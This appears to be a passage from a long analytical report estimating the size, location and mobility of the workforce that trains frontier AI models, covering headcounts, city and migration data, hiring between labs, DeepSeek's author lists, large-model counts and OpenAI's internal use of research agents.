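The low total is probably too low and the high total too high, because each would be right only if every developer were at the same end of its range. OpenAI's low figure of 370 is particularly hard to believe, since the company was advertising about 50 research jobs at a time. The total seems most likely to be between 5,000 and 15,000, though the evidence doesn't rule out a figure somewhat outside that range.

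Better headcounts would not narrow the estimate much. Replacing OpenAI's assumed 5,300 employees with 8,000 raises its contribution to the total by about half. At Anthropic, where the headcount is known, the choice between research openings and technical departments changes the estimate by a factor of 4.6. A count of how many people work on training would help most. Developers could make one from their own records but have little reason to publish it.

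The high total is only slightly larger than the number of authors at NeurIPS 2025 and about a twentieth of Rathinam and Kinoshita's estimate for AI developers in the United States alone. The low total is more than 30 times Brookings's figure of perhaps 100 people, which covered a narrower group.

The five American-owned developers account for between 71% and 74% of the total in all three cases. In the conference data, by contrast, researchers working in China outnumber those in the United States. The American-owned share is less certain than its stability suggests, because it depends largely on the assumptions about Chinese companies. If each of the six Chinese companies had 1,000 training staff and the other middle figures stayed the same, the share would fall to 53%. Ownership also differs from location, since OpenAI's British staff live in Britain but work for an American company.

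No developer has more than a fifth of the workforce in any of the three cases. This estimate also assumes that the three American-owned developers without their own counts resemble the two with better data.

Investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that Anthropic's employees have a median tenure of roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). The company's growth makes this estimate plausible. Having tripled in a year, Anthropic would have been half its present size less than eight months earlier, so at least half of its employees must have joined since then.

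Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. If 61% of them were technical, no more than about 570 of today's 2,970 technical staff are likely to have been in technical departments then. The other four-fifths are newer to the company, but some of them had already trained models for other developers. Anthropic added almost 1,900 technical staff in a year, so it can recruit and absorb more newcomers in a year than it had technical staff at the start.

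## What labour-market and migration data show about cities, borders and moves between labs

Staff counts give a rough size for the frontier training workforce, but they do not show where its members live or how often they change employers. Job advertisements, online career profiles and migration records provide some evidence on both, though mostly for a much larger group of AI workers. That group is as widely spread across North America as if it were divided equally among 20 to 26 cities. Frontier work is probably much more concentrated, though public data do not show by how much. Experts often move between developers, and losing a few dozen of them has not visibly stopped any leading developer from producing new models.

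### Metropolitan areas

The most recent city figures come from the property firm CBRE, which uses LinkedIn data to count technology workers with AI skills. CBRE's *Rapid Growth of AI-Related Jobs Strengthens Top North American Markets* (2026) gives a total of 751,000 for the United States and Canada in June 2026, with just over half in the ten largest markets. The last two columns of the table are calculated from CBRE's counts.

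| Market | AI workers | Share of total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 98,699 | 13.1% | 0.0173 |
| New York | 67,949 | 9.0% | 0.0082 |
| Seattle | 41,591 | 5.5% | 0.0031 |
| Washington, D.C. | 33,515 | 4.5% | 0.0020 |
| Toronto | 33,419 | 4.4% | 0.0020 |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | 29,840 | 4.0% | 0.0016 |
| Los Angeles and Orange County | 28,600 | 3.8% | 0.0015 |
| Boston | 27,494 | 3.7% | 0.0013 |
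| Chicago | 21,207 | 2.8% | 0.0008 |
| Atlanta | 19,576 | 2.6% | 0.0007 |
| Top ten | 401,890 | 53.5% | 0.038 |

The ten largest markets alone bring the Herfindahl index to at least 0.038. The other 46.5% of workers live in markets no larger than Atlanta. They add almost nothing to the index if they are scattered among very many small places, and about 0.012 if they are all in markets the size of Atlanta. The index therefore lies between 0.038 and 0.05, which is equivalent to 20 to 26 equal-sized cities.

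AI job advertisements are also geographically concentrated. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) found that the Bay Area had 13% of American AI job postings. The 30 leading metropolitan areas in that study account for two-thirds of the country's AI job market, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report*. California's share of AI postings fell from more than 25% in 2012 to about 17% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, as employers elsewhere started looking for the same skills.

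Most of these jobs have little to do with training models. Stanford HAI's state figures imply about 995,000 American postings in 2025 that asked for AI skills. Rathinam and Kinoshita, using advertisements from the same data company, Lightcast, found only 331,445 that year for jobs building AI systems, about a third as many. CBRE's count also includes workers whose existing jobs have come to require AI skills, which helps explain why it grew by 45% in a year when the whole American technology workforce grew by 1.8%.

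CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* reports that the technology industry employs only 52% of the Bay Area's AI specialists, and that a fifth of those in New York work in financial services. It also reports that the four largest American markets have 37% of the national total, which implies about 653,000 AI workers in the United States.

The middle estimate for the training workforce of the five American-owned frontier developers was about 7,500 people, or roughly 1% of that total. The Bay Area alone added more than 20,000 AI workers in a year. The table would therefore barely change if a frontier developer moved its whole research staff to another city.

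In the San Francisco Bay Area, 26% of technology workers have AI skills (98,699 of 375,730), compared with 17% in New York. *New York added 30,640 tech workers in 3 years* (Estrada, 2026) mistakenly describes these percentages as AI's share of job postings. AI's share of Bay Area technology postings was much higher, at 57% in June. Estrada also reports that the area's technology workforce shrank by 23,900 between 2022 and 2025, so the region has been gaining AI workers while losing other technology workers.

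Frontier work may be more concentrated than AI work in general, because newer kinds of AI work seem to start in fewer places. In 2023, when generative AI was still new to most employers, six metropolitan areas had nearly half of the job postings that mentioned it, according to Axios' *AI boom's big winners are all in four states* (2023). In 2026 those areas had about 40% of the broader group that CBRE counts in the United States. The two measures differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

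The Bay Area has attracted 80% of American venture capital for AI since 2020 and has most of the country's largest AI start-ups, according to CBRE. If frontier researchers were distributed like that funding, the index for the United States would be at least 0.64, equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized cities. That is probably too high, because a company based in the Bay Area can hire researchers elsewhere and spend much of its funding on distant data centres. The venture capital data also exclude research that established companies such as Google and Meta fund from revenue. Still, the Bay Area's share of American frontier researchers is probably several times its 15% share of American AI workers.

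### Movement across borders

Stanford HAI also reports on a narrower group, people who write AI papers, file patents or release models. Its data come from the company Zeki and cover people outside China. The United States had 220,520 people in this group in 2025, which was 42% of the total for the 21 countries listed and more than four times as many as India, which ranked second.

The United States is still gaining such people, but much more slowly. According to Stanford HAI, net migration to the country (arrivals minus departures) fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These values are twelve-month rolling averages and appear to be monthly, which would make the annual gain about 3,900 people at the peak and 312 in 2025, or 0.14% of the American group.

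Stanford HAI's summary describes the change differently, as an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of researchers and developers moving to the United States. This seems to refer to the net flow, which can fall sharply even if arrivals hold steady. If 1,000 people arrive each month and 700 leave, the net gain is 300. If departures then rise to 974 while arrivals stay the same, the gain falls to 26. The net figure does not show whether it has become harder to keep existing staff or to attract new ones, and the two problems call for different policies.

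Migration figures also depend on which group is counted. Stanford HAI reports that Canada gained 1.2 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025. But Canada had a net loss of about seven people a month among the authors and inventors. It may be attracting people who apply AI while losing some of those who publish research. The United States had a small net gain on both measures.

Chinese researchers already in the United States have mostly stayed. In the Carnegie follow-up described above, 87% were still there after six years, an average loss of about 2.3% a year, which a growing field can easily replace. The sample is small, with a margin of error of around seven percentage points, and the follow-up came too early to capture the full effect of recent visa changes.

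A presidential proclamation in September 2025 imposed a $100,000 payment, initially for twelve months, on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. The immigration service explained the next month that the payment did not apply to people already in the country who were changing their status. A California employer could therefore hire a Chinese student finishing a doctorate in the state without paying the fee, but would have to pay it to hire a researcher directly from Beijing.

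Frontier developers can afford the payment, which would be a few per cent of one year's costs for a recruit as expensive as OpenAI's average British employee. Universities and small companies have less money to spare, and they train many of the people frontier developers later hire.

Policy towards students has been less predictable. In May 2025 the State Department announced it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August the president said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The uncertainty might deter a student choosing where to spend five years on a doctorate, even if no new restriction ever applied.

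The H-1B payment took effect too late in 2025 to explain most of the fall in net migration. Stanford HAI also reports an 80% drop in the last year alone. If that figure refers to the same net flow, the monthly gain had already fallen from about 325 in 2022 to 130 in 2024, and about two-thirds of the decline came before 2025.

China has tried to stop its experts from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that March that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company held their passports.

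Such limits protect a programme from foreign recruiters but make it harder for its staff to learn from colleagues abroad. They also complicate the evidence on retention, because a researcher who chose to stay in China looks the same in career records as one who was unable to leave.

### Hiring between firms

Most experts who leave a developer go to another employer in the same country. The largest study of these moves is *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The study searched job titles and descriptions in about 535 million employment records from 58 countries for 213 AI-related terms. It counted a move whenever someone left an AI job at one company and took any job at another. It covered companies listed on stock exchanges in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, and treated each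 region as a separate network.

AI hiring became more concentrated. Among companies that hired at least one AI worker in a given year, the top tenth made 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The equivalent share for other workers stayed at about 83%, so AI hiring became more like hiring in the wider labour market.

Companies that had already hired more workers were also more likely to make the next hire. Li and colleagues modelled a company's chance of making that hire as proportional to kᵅ, where k is the number of workers it has already hired. If α equals 1, a company with ten times as many past hires as another is ten times as likely to make the next one. For AI workers, α was 1.046 in the United States and 1.239 in Southeast Asia, which makes the larger company about 11 and 17 times as likely, respectively. For other American workers, α was 0.965, or about nine times as likely.

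The companies at the centre of the network nevertheless kept changing. To find them, Li and colleagues used PageRank, a measure that gives a company a high score if it hires from other companies with high scores:

PRᵢ = (1 − d)/N + d × Σⱼ (PRⱼ × wⱼᵢ / sⱼ)

Here wⱼᵢ is the number of workers who moved from company j to company i in a year, sⱼ is the number who left company j for any company in the network, N is the number of companies, and d is set to 0.85. Hiring five of the ten people who left a central company therefore raises the score more than hiring five of the ten who left an obscure one.

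The core here is the top tenth of companies by this score. In an average year, 72.6% of American core companies stayed in the core, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. In Europe the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%, and in Southeast Asia 32.0% and 79.8%.

Both findings could partly reflect the size of the networks. If 100 companies make 120 hires and each makes at least one, the top ten can account for at most 30 hires, or 25%. With 1,200 hires, they could account for up to 92.5%. Measured concentration can therefore rise as the number of AI moves grows, even if employers have not changed their behaviour. In a small network, a few moves can also push a company into or out of the core, which would make AI companies' positions look less secure than those of other companies. The turnover is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the contrast with other workers may be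 overstated.

The study also covers a much broader workforce than the one that trains frontier models. Its search terms included robotics, automation products and hardware as well as machine learning. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central American companies in 2022. The study counted jobs without a usable title or description as unrelated to AI.

The study's biggest gap is private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private throughout the period, so it does not record moves from Google to either of them. It also does not record doctoral students joining Google from a university, or anyone moving between regions, and it includes no Chinese companies. Online profile data misses people who keep no profile. Li and colleagues stopped at 2022, partly because later records of job changes were less complete, so the study does not cover the fiercest competition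 for frontier researchers, which began soon afterwards.

### Departures as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that changes one thing for some people or organisations but not others, so that researchers can compare them almost as if they had run an experiment. When many experts leave a developer at once, researchers might be able to tell from its later models how much it depended on them. Three episodes come close to being natural experiments of this kind, though all are hard to interpret.

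In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign after the board dismissed the chief executive. Within five days the board agreed to bring him back. OpenAI continued to release leading models, including GPT-4o the following May, but because the employees stayed, this doesn't show whether it could have replaced them.

The employees' threat to leave shows how much bargaining power a workforce has when nearly all of it acts together. But investors were also putting pressure on the board, so it is impossible to tell how much the letter alone achieved. Microsoft had also offered to hire the employees. If they had gone, OpenAI might have collapsed while much of its expertise continued at Microsoft, which had plenty of money and chips.

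Meta's 2025 recruitment drive had brought in more than 50 AI researchers and engineers by August, including over 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google, according to The Wall Street Journal. Neither OpenAI nor Google visibly lost its ability to train frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Google released Gemini 3 in November, though GPT-5 is weak evidence because most of the work on it must have taken place before the recruits left.

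Meta's experience suggests that skilled recruits still need many months to build a new system together. The company already had chips, money and experienced staff, yet it did not release its next family of models, Muse, to the public until 2026. But Meta was also reorganising its AI division and cut about 600 jobs there in October 2025, which could have slowed the work or sped it up.

In June 2026, two senior Google AI researchers left for OpenAI and Anthropic within a week, according to Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). In *六天连失四将*, the Chinese technology site TMTPost counted four senior departures in six days and described them as part of a systematic dismantling of Google DeepMind's core team. By August, The Week was calling the losses an exodus in the headline of *Google* (2026).

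Four people would be less than 0.3% of Google DeepMind's training workforce, based on the middle estimate of roughly 1,500. That is too few to call an "exodus", although a few senior people can matter more than their share of the staff. Google has since released more Gemini models and is still a leading developer. The effect of the departures will take longer to judge, because people who left in June could have made many of the decisions behind models released in the autumn.

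The time lag is only one reason it is hard to establish whether staff moves affect model quality. Some people leave because a project is failing, in which case the model would have been weak even if they had stayed. Others wait until a successful model is finished. A developer may also offer enormous pay because it has fallen behind. The amount of computing power, the data and the training methods all change between one model and the next as well.

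Li and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. They matched companies that had risen sharply in the hiring network with similar companies that had not, and found that the business value of the rising companies afterwards grew by about 10% relative to the others. Even with well over a hundred such cases, they could not rule out that good prospects had attracted both the workers and the investors. A study of OpenAI, Meta or Google would have only one case at a time and no similar company that kept all its staff for comparison.

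These episodes are reasonable evidence that not every senior researcher is indispensable. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of losing many staff at once, because colleagues usually share skills. Suppose a developer needs 100 separate skills and exactly three people have each one. If a random 2% of the staff leave, the chance of losing all three people with a particular skill is about 0.02³, or eight in a million, so the developer will almost certainly keep every skill. If half the staff leave, the chance is about 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the developer can expect to lose 12 or 13 skills.

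Real recruitment is less random, since a rival may hire a whole team, including all three people. In either case, a developer could lose 20 people with little trouble but be unable to cope with losing several hundred.

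## What model author lists and new entrants show about how many people training takes

Author lists and the history of late starters are better evidence of how many people a developer needs than departures, which give some idea of how many it can lose. About 150 researchers and engineers at DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund founded in 2023, produced a model close to the frontier by the end of 2024. By the middle of 2025, at least twelve organisations had trained models on a scale that only three had reached by the end of 2023. Some executives say that fewer than 1,000 people in the world can build a frontier model. That is believable as a count of people who could lead the work, but not of everyone it requires.

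### Who gets credit for a model

Developers often release a new model with a technical report that credits the people who worked on it. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted the names for two DeepSeek models and for OpenAI's o1. The Kimi K2 figure in the table comes from the references of the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Brazilian model. The Gemini figure comes from Google's own report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

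| Model | Developer | Year | People credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Google | 2025 | more than 3,000 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 2024 | 265 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 197 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 194 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 2025 | at least 109 |

Google's list is at least 15 times as long as either of DeepSeek's, but that ratio is a poor measure of how much harder Gemini was to train. The Google report covers a family of four models, and large companies can credit anyone who helped with testing, safety or products. The middle estimate above for Google DeepMind's training workforce was about 1,500, so either that estimate is too low or half the people on the list did something other than train models. Both could be partly true.

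DeepSeek's V3 report is more useful because it lists people by role. Zegart and Johnston counted 148 people in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation (labelling and writing examples) and 17 in business and compliance. Two more worked in research and engineering and in one of the other groups. In total, 150 people worked in research and engineering, and nearly a quarter of those listed did only other jobs.

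Rules for giving credit also change. DeepSeek's first paper listed 86 authors and separately thanked 53 people in annotation, business, compliance and design, 40 of whom became authors of later papers. The number of listed authors more than doubled in about a year, from 86 to 197. If the first paper had listed all 53 as authors, the increase would have been 42%, from 139 to 197.

Some reports mark a smaller group as "core contributors", and R1 lists 18 among its 194 names. These 18 started with V3, which the rest of the company had already trained, so R1 is not evidence that 18 people can build a frontier model. The label identifies who led one project and doesn't show how many colleagues could have led it instead.

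Author lists also leave people out. They rarely include contractors who label data, staff who run rented data centres or outside programmers whose free software every developer uses. The o1 list comes from a system card, a document mainly about safety testing. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on an earlier model, so people who worked only on that model may not appear.

For a small company, an author list is a useful check on headcount. Moonshot's list for Kimi K2 equals at least a third of the roughly 300 people the company employed the following April. DeepSeek's 197 authors outnumber the 150 staff that VnExpress reported at about the same time. The staff figure may have been out of date, or the authors may have included interns and people who had left.

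### The claim that fewer than 1,000 people can do it

The figure of 1,000 goes back at least to December 2024. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), the interviewer proposed the number, asking the head of AI at Databricks, a data company, whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model. The executive answered "Yeah" without giving a count. He had just explained that scaling a model up takes infrastructure specialists, whom he did not regard as AI talent "per se" and whose numbers he thought were growing. The figure therefore seems to leave out people a training run needs.

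The head of Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence gave a more careful estimate in August 2025, in Heath's interview *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. He said he would trust fewer than 150 people to train a frontier model with a giant computing budget. He added that another 500 or so would be extremely valuable to a project that already had enough of those 150. Asked whether the total was still below 1,000, he said it probably was.

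This is one person's judgement, but an informed one, because he had led research and engineering at OpenAI and then the language-model effort at Google. People in his position know the veterans of American laboratories best and could easily overlook a team in Hangzhou or Beijing. Both executives were also competing to hire these experts and cited their scarcity to explain why companies paid them so much. The estimate of 100 in Brookings is even weaker.

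The author lists rule out the broadest reading of the claim. DeepSeek's 150 researchers and engineers, the 109 or more people behind Kimi K2 and the 265 on OpenAI's list total at least 524 people at three developers. Google's list has three times as many people as the supposed world total. Even if two-thirds of them had little to do with training, the other 1,000 would bring the total for the four developers to about 1,500.

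The claim is plausible as a count of possible leaders. Twelve organisations had trained very large models by mid-2025, so 150 leaders would be about 12 or 13 for each. If each had as many core contributors as R1, which had 18, the total would be 216, more than 150 but well under 1,000. The comparison is rough because being a core contributor to one paper is not the same as being trusted with a billion dollars' worth of chips.

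The head of Amazon's laboratory also gave a reason the group stays small. In ordinary software, one programmer can build the save button while another builds cloud storage. In a model, every team's work changes the same set of parameters, so choices in pre-training affect post-training in ways that are hard to predict. He thought this gave model training some of the worst diseconomies of scale he had seen, and that the best projects could use only a limited number of people.

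If he is right, the apparent shortage of talent is partly a shortage of opportunities to lead very large training runs, and far more people might be able to lead one than have had the chance. Only a few dozen such runs had taken place by the time he spoke, and each had room for a limited number of leaders.

He also told Heath that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. Recruits from physics or quantitative finance become useful very quickly, he said, if they work alongside a couple of people who have learned the lessons of earlier training attempts. That is fast enough to replace experts who leave gradually, provided that some of the old team stays to teach, but too slow to save a programme that loses everyone at once.

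According to Ma, Altman bet in 2025 that a "medium-sized handful of people" would make the breakthroughs needed for superintelligence. That prediction is about making discoveries, but a company can train a competitive model using other people's discoveries, as DeepSeek largely did.

### DeepSeek's team

DeepSeek published its first paper in January 2024 and released R1 a year later. The model did well enough on reasoning tests to alarm investors in American technology companies. If DeepSeek could get that far so quickly, either the necessary experience was more common than the executives thought or the company had found another source of it.

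DeepSeek's first five papers have 223 authors. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to trace where those authors had studied and worked. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had been only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American one, usually just a year.

Johnston and Zegart's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026, added DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers to the analysis, which raised the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions, and 70.3% of those who had moved between countries ended up in China.

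| | First five papers | All seven papers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese institutions | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Any American institution | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |

Johnston and Zegart conclude that China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. The data support this for at least half of DeepSeek's team. But the share of authors with American experience rose by about five percentage points as the company grew, so the data don't show that DeepSeek is becoming more independent of American training. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on every paper have purely Chinese careers, so foreign experience seems to be more common among the longest-serving authors than in the whole group.

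These percentages are imprecise. The purely Chinese share could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, depending on the 85 authors without known affiliations. Many of them are probably young people with few earlier publications, which would point towards the higher end. OpenAlex can also confuse people who share a name. In the first study, it listed some DeepSeek authors as currently affiliated with an American children's hospital, a health insurer and a drug company, which are probably mistaken matches. Such errors would make the team look more international and more widely cited than it is.

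The study calls the 31 people who worked on all of the first five papers the "Key Team". That group could not have exceeded 39, however many experienced researchers DeepSeek had, because the third paper had only 39 contributors. Another 50 people worked on four of the five, so the 81 people who worked on at least four papers in 13 months are a better measure of DeepSeek's experienced staff in early 2025.

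The number of people credited on every DeepSeek paper was still 31 after the count grew from five papers to seven. Anyone on all seven was also on the first five, so if Johnston and Zegart counted the same way both times, these are the same 31 people and none of them had dropped off the credits by April 2026. DeepSeek therefore hasn't had to find out whether it could replace them.

DeepSeek also made good use of timing. The head of Amazon's laboratory argued that every change in how developers train models gives newcomers an opening, because the methods the leaders spent years perfecting then matter less. In his view, DeepSeek caught up by skipping some of the steps its rivals had taken and going straight to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

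DeepSeek has stayed competitive since then, at least in its own tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the company's largest new model with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing tasks in Chinese. DeepSeek's model won 350 of 527 comparisons on reports and lost 162. A Chinese company has an advantage in Chinese writing, so this result is weak evidence of how the two models compare in programming or science.

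### How many organisations have trained large models

The number of organisations that have completed a very large training run is another measure of how widely the skill has spread. A common threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations, because the European Union's AI Act uses it to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023. When Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, surveyed the field a year later, there were still only a few models of that size. Epoch AI has since listed 33, the latest of them from about the middle of 2025. They came from twelve developers:

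- seven American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection
- three Chinese: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, now called Z.ai
- one French, Mistral, and one Saudi, Aramco.

By the end of 2023, only OpenAI, Google and Inflection had released a model of this size. The number of developers quadrupled over about the next 18 months, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still made 19 of the 33 models.

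The count of twelve is approximate. Most developers don't disclose how much computing they use, and Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch found another 22 models that might be above the threshold. A developer that has trained one large model also may not be able to train another. Inflection, for example, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. The count also misses some capable teams, such as DeepSeek, which got close to the frontier with less computing than the threshold.

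Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 165 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90% chance of between 103 and 306. They projected the total computing available for AI, assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in the past.

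It is too early to judge this forecast, because Kumar and Manning started from about 30 models in April 2025 and Epoch AI's count of 33 is from only a few months later. Steady growth from 30 to 165 would be about 58% a year, or roughly 65 models by the end of 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months, which would fit the forecast but is also an expectation rather than a count.

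A second forecast uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give about 118 at the start of 2029. Kumar and Manning's central figure for that date is 81, with a range of 45 to 148, so the two forecasts agree fairly well. Both rely on the same Epoch AI database, so they would share any errors in it.

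A fixed computing threshold becomes easier to reach every year, so neither forecast means that 165 teams will soon be at the frontier. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in its most recent summary used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the European threshold, and the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Kumar and Manning also counted models that use at least a tenth as much computing as the largest run to date, and expected only 14 to 16 new ones each year until 2028. Seven or eight developers each releasing two such models a year would account for that total.

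The number of organisations with some experience of large training runs is rising quickly, while the number at the frontier may hardly be rising. The first number matters more for replacing lost experts, because an engineer who has trained a model at a fiftieth of the frontier's scale has met many, but not all, of the same problems.

### How far behind the open models are

A new team can start with at least the best open-weight model, since the parameters, or weights, of such models are free to download. Epoch AI measured the lag mentioned earlier, six to seven months in cyber capabilities, for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its test.

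The lag can be longer on other tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had models play the board game Risk against the clock. Two copies of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, played against two copies of an older closed model. Kimi was about as good as GPT-4.1 and somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released 10 to 13 months earlier. Speed matters in the game as well as intelligence, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat some of OpenAI's newer models, so the exact number of months shouldn't be given much weight. Still, a model that looks only half a year behind on one test can be a year or more behind on another.

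Both comparisons use models that companies have released. Rahman and colleagues point out that developers may keep some large models secret, in which case open models are further behind the best existing systems than public tests suggest.

### What a new team can copy and what it has to learn

A team that starts from an open-weight model avoids the cost of pre-training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how one team post-trained DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, adjusting all of the model's parameters. It appeared in July 2026, about three months after DeepSeek released the model. A group that had never pre-trained anything on that scale could in principle do the same and have a strong model within months.

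Technical reports describe a model's design and the main choices behind its training. A team that copies those choices can skip many of the experiments that led to them, and avoiding the failed ones may be the greatest benefit. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $6 million, while outside experts cited by Zegart and Johnston put the true computing cost nearer to half a billion dollars. Those estimates are disputed and may cover different things, but the gap suggests that the final run was a small part of what DeepSeek spent learning how to train the model.

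A report also leaves out what the engineers learned from their experiments. It may give the right setting for the optimiser without explaining how they knew the previous setting was going wrong, or what they would try if the data or the chips changed. Weights are even less informative, since they contain the result of the training but none of the reasoning behind it. A team that has only downloaded and adapted models would be poorly prepared to pre-train a larger one, and would depend on others to release the next generation.

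DeepSeek's history gives a rough idea of how long that learning takes. The company released V3 less than two years after its founding, and dozens of people who had worked on its earlier papers also worked on later ones. It benefited from methods published by American laboratories and from some staff with foreign experience. A team starting today would have far more to read, including DeepSeek's own papers, but would have to match much more advanced models.

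Experienced researchers also need a lot of money. The head of Amazon's laboratory had co-founded Adept, a start-up with experienced researchers and $450 million. He took most of its technical team to Amazon because he expected the remaining research problems to require computing clusters costing tens of billions of dollars. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) argued that other well-known researchers who had left large companies still needed chips, data and investors willing to accept years of losses. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

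Governments could supply that kind of money. Robinson, Segerie and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a partnership of "bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models. Such a partnership would need perhaps 150 researchers and engineers, including some with experience of large training runs. DeepSeek's example suggests that it could find them, though paying for the chips would probably be harder.

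## What laboratories report about the share of research done by AI

A team of 150 people can do more today than DeepSeek's 150 could in 2024, because AI agents now do part of the work. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks, such as writing, testing and fixing a program. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents worked about three days for every day its researchers worked. By October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, probably in large part because of AI.

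Three quantities are easy to confuse here. Tool use is the amount of AI labour a developer's staff use, in hours or dollars. Output per researcher is how much useful work each person does. The pace of progress is how quickly the models improve. Tool use has grown far faster than the pace of progress, so it is a poor guide to how many researchers a developer could do without.

### Agent use inside OpenAI

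OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives an unusually detailed account of AI labour at a frontier developer. At the start of the year, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

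In October Epoch AI estimated that this use, valued at the same customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. The estimate allows the growth rate to change partway through the year, so it describes only the latest period. Growth that fast cannot last long, because another year of monthly doubling would take the median researcher from $600 to about $2.5 million a day. It may already have slowed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen 2026) reports that top researchers were using up to $23,000 worth a day in November. If that figure is comparable with the $7,000 of mid-August, use by the heaviest users roughly tripled in three months, whereas monthly doubling would have multiplied it by eight.

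OpenAI also sorted the agents' work by type, and every type grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest type at the start of the year. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably, while high-level planning remained a very small share. These shares are based on how much text the agents produce, which understates planning because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence.

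In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of chips had grown a great deal too, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

OpenAI had another AI system judge whether agents succeeded in sessions where the outcome was clear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November the company published a follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). By then agents were finishing 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at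 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents can meet this definition and still need steering on most of the longer tasks. Altman had set the goal in October 2025, along with a second goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

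People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### Why tool use grows faster than progress

Suppose each improvement to a model takes ten weeks and has to be finished before the next can start. Then suppose AI agents could write the code eight times as fast but help with nothing else.

| Step | Before agents | With agents |
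|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea and judging the result | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Writing the code | 4 weeks | half a week |
| Running the experiment on the chips | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Total | 10 weeks | 6.5 weeks |

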